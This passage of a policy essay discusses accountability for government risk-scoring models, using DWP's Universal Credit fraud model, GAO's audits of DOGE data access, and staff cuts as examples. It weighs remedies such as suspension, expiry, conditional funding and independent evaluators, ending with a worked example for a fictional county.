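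Pressure from Parliament does seem to get more of these transparency records published. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) reports that the number across government rose from 33 to 125 in a year, after the committee complained about how few there were. Only 11 mention fraud.

One real improvement for claimants came from feedback rather than reporting duties. DWP stopped routinely suspending Universal Credit claims that its software had flagged, and a senior official told MPs that this was in response to feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. People notice a stopped payment and can complain about it. They are much less likely to notice that their age group gets more checks than it should, so complaints can't replace statistical reports.

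DWP is now testing another model, which would pick existing claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that some of the criteria will stay confidential.

### A right to inspect, and agencies that ignore it

Readers of DWP's assessment cannot check the department's figures. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, had more access. It visited DWP and saw classified material when it looked into possible discrimination by the advances model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the IMA would take no further action.

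Leaving nationality out of a model doesn't stop it from referring more non-UK nationals, because other facts about a claim can be correlated with nationality. DWP's published ratio of 2.27 shows that this happened. The IMA may have seen a good explanation, but the public can't check it. A private inspection is still better than none, but it would be more convincing if the inspector could publish the tests it ran.

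Inspection is impossible when an agency simply refuses. In September 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, reported on an 18-month audit of six agencies. It wanted to know which systems staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, could open and whether the agencies had protected the data. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, describes the responses:

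| Agency | Response to GAO |
|---|---|
| Department of Veterans Affairs, Small Business Administration | Did not respond to requests about access |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Gave some information, but disputed GAO's authority to do the audit |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Securities and Exchange Commission, Department of Education | Gave incomplete information, citing lawsuits or the nature of the information |

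GAO established that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies, but not how much access they had. It could not assure Congress that the safeguards had worked.

At the Treasury, by comparison, GAO could examine security rules and documents. These records helped it establish, in *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), that one DOGE employee had access to three federal payment systems in early 2025. GAO made six recommendations, including blocking unencrypted transfers of payment data. It reports that the Treasury bureau agreed with three and took no position on the others.

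These audits examined access to data, and neither tested an AI model. But Veterans Affairs, which did not answer GAO's questions about who opens its databases, also reported nearly half of the government's high-impact AI uses. It could probably ignore a request for a model's test results too.

GAO says it already has a statutory right to the records, so a law or agreement that grants a right of inspection also needs to set a consequence for refusing. In the fictional county, for instance, the rules could stop judges from receiving the tool's scores if the county doesn't give the auditor the linked records within 30 days.

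### Who is left to do the checking?

Agencies also need staff who can test a model and act on the results. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop for AI tasks was "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contractors. He would let AI tools do the work and report back, while giving them minimal privileges and monitoring them continuously. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also quotes a Customs and Border Protection adviser who wants to keep humans involved.

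This is one official's opinion about AI agents and network security, so it is weak evidence about risk scores. It is consistent with what happened at the IRS, where work on validating models stalled around the time of its staff cuts. In 2026, the UK technology ministry moved staff effort away from AI ethics guidance to replace outdated systems faster, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

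Staff cuts probably hinder corrections to models more than reporting. An agency can produce a yearly report by rerunning last year's program, but if older claimants are getting too many checks, staff have to work out why before they can fix the problem.

### Objections to regular reporting

Critics of regular reporting can argue that officials get used to bad reports. DWP's accounts are a good example. In July 2026 the head of the National Audit Office (NAO) qualified them for the 38th year running because of fraud and error in benefits. The NAO's *Report on Accounts* (2026) also repeats a complaint the NAO has made since 2018–19, that DWP blames claimants for not declaring income from other benefits even when DWP's own records show that income. Overpayments of this kind came to £62 million in 2025–26, and the NAO and DWP still disagree about who is at fault.

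However, the same yearly measurements show that overpayments of Universal Credit fell from 9.7% of spending to 8.5% in a year. The audits may not have caused the fall, but without them Parliament couldn't reliably tell whether DWP was making progress. The 38th adverse opinion has much the same consequences as the first, though. A rule that applied stronger measures when a finding recurred would address this better than less frequent reporting.

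Another objection is that reports use up money that could pay for repairs. If each monthly report in the fictional county took $15,000 of staff time, the reports would cost $180,000 a year, as much as retraining the tool. That is a good reason to automate the monthly figures or publish fewer of them. In May 2026 DWP moved its general Universal Credit statistics from monthly to quarterly publication, and Dodd (2026) argues in *Katie Dodd to Ed Humpherson benefits statistics consultation* that this still meets users' needs. The county would still need the yearly accuracy test, because without it the county wouldn't know whether it needed to pay for a repair.

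The most serious objection is that agencies can choose measures that make their models look good. New York City's impact ratio can also make a bad tool look good, even though the city chose the measure. A useless tool that picked applicants at random would pass easily, because its ratio would be close to 1 in a large enough sample. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who developed software for these audits, list the metrics and the reliability of the data among the law's problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). DWP's headline figure, that its model finds fraud about three times as well as a random sample, doesn't show who is harmed by the model's mistakes.

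Besides fixing the measures in advance, the oversight body should require the agency to publish the underlying counts, so that readers can calculate measures the agency didn't choose. DWP, for example, read its result for couples as a good one, but its table included both ratios, so anyone can see the problem.

### What should follow a late or bad report?

A reporting duty is stronger if something happens automatically when the agency misses its deadline, or when the results are poor.

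| Remedy | If the report is late | If the results are bad | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension by default | Use stops until the report arrives | Use stops until a repair passes its tests | Yes: federal high-impact AI, New York City hiring tools |
| Expiry of authority | Permission ends on a set date unless the oversight body renews it | The body can refuse to renew | For US data-matching agreements; a proposal for the models discussed here |
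| Conditional funding | Money for new models stops | New money waits for the repair | Only in part: California paid for pilot courts' data systems |
| Independent evaluator | The evaluator can publish its own test | The evaluator can publish what the agency left out | Yes: PATTERN |
| Deadline for a written response | The agency must explain the delay | The agency must state what it will do, and when | Yes: Parliament, West Midlands Police |

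The two trials of suspension, the toughest-sounding measure, were both flawed because owners could exempt their own tools. Federal agencies could escape the April 2026 deadline by removing a label, and New York employers can decide that their tool isn't covered. Owners who could have a tool switched off have a strong reason to argue that the rules don't apply, so someone else has to decide which tools the rules cover.

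Suspending a model also has drawbacks. Every Universal Credit claimant had to attend an appointment before receiving an advance until DWP introduced its model and other automated checks. Suspending the model could bring back some of those appointments or let more fraud through. Suspending PATTERN could delay the credits that low-risk prisoners earn toward release. These drawbacks don't justify keeping a harmful model, but an oversight body can't credibly threaten suspension until the agency has a tested fallback.

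Expiry is easier to apply because nobody has to prove that the model is bad. The agency has to persuade the oversight body to renew the model, whereas under most current rules the body has to find the time and evidence to stop it. Renewal could become a formality, but requiring a current accuracy report with every application would help prevent that.

Conditional funding could easily backfire, because taking money from an agency that reports late may leave it with even fewer analysts. It would be better to protect the budget for testing and hold back money for new models. For example, Parliament could make funding for DWP's next fraud model depend on evidence that retraining had reduced the disparities in the first one.

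Independent evaluators have the best record so far. They found PATTERN's faulty weights, and the Comptroller's auditors found far more possible violations than New York City's enforcers did. But evaluators need access, which GAO was largely denied, and they usually can't order corrections.

A deadline for a written response is the remedy that takes the least effort to impose, but it is also the easiest to evade. On October 9, 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what share DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The answer, given 13 days later in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It included none of the figures. The statement may be accurate, because the advances model refers requests to staff for review before payment,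 but the MP learned nothing from it about how that model performs.

The fictional county could combine several of these remedies. If its yearly report, due on June 30, hasn't appeared by July 31, an outside evaluator receives the linked records and writes the report. If there is still no report by October 31, judges stop seeing the scores. If the report shows that the tool has missed an agreed standard, the county has 60 days to choose between recalibrating, retraining and withdrawing it, and to name a date and the figure that would show success. The tool's authority expires after three years regardless. The county should set aside the evaluator's fee at the start of each year, so that a budget cut can't remove the only person able to write an overdue report.
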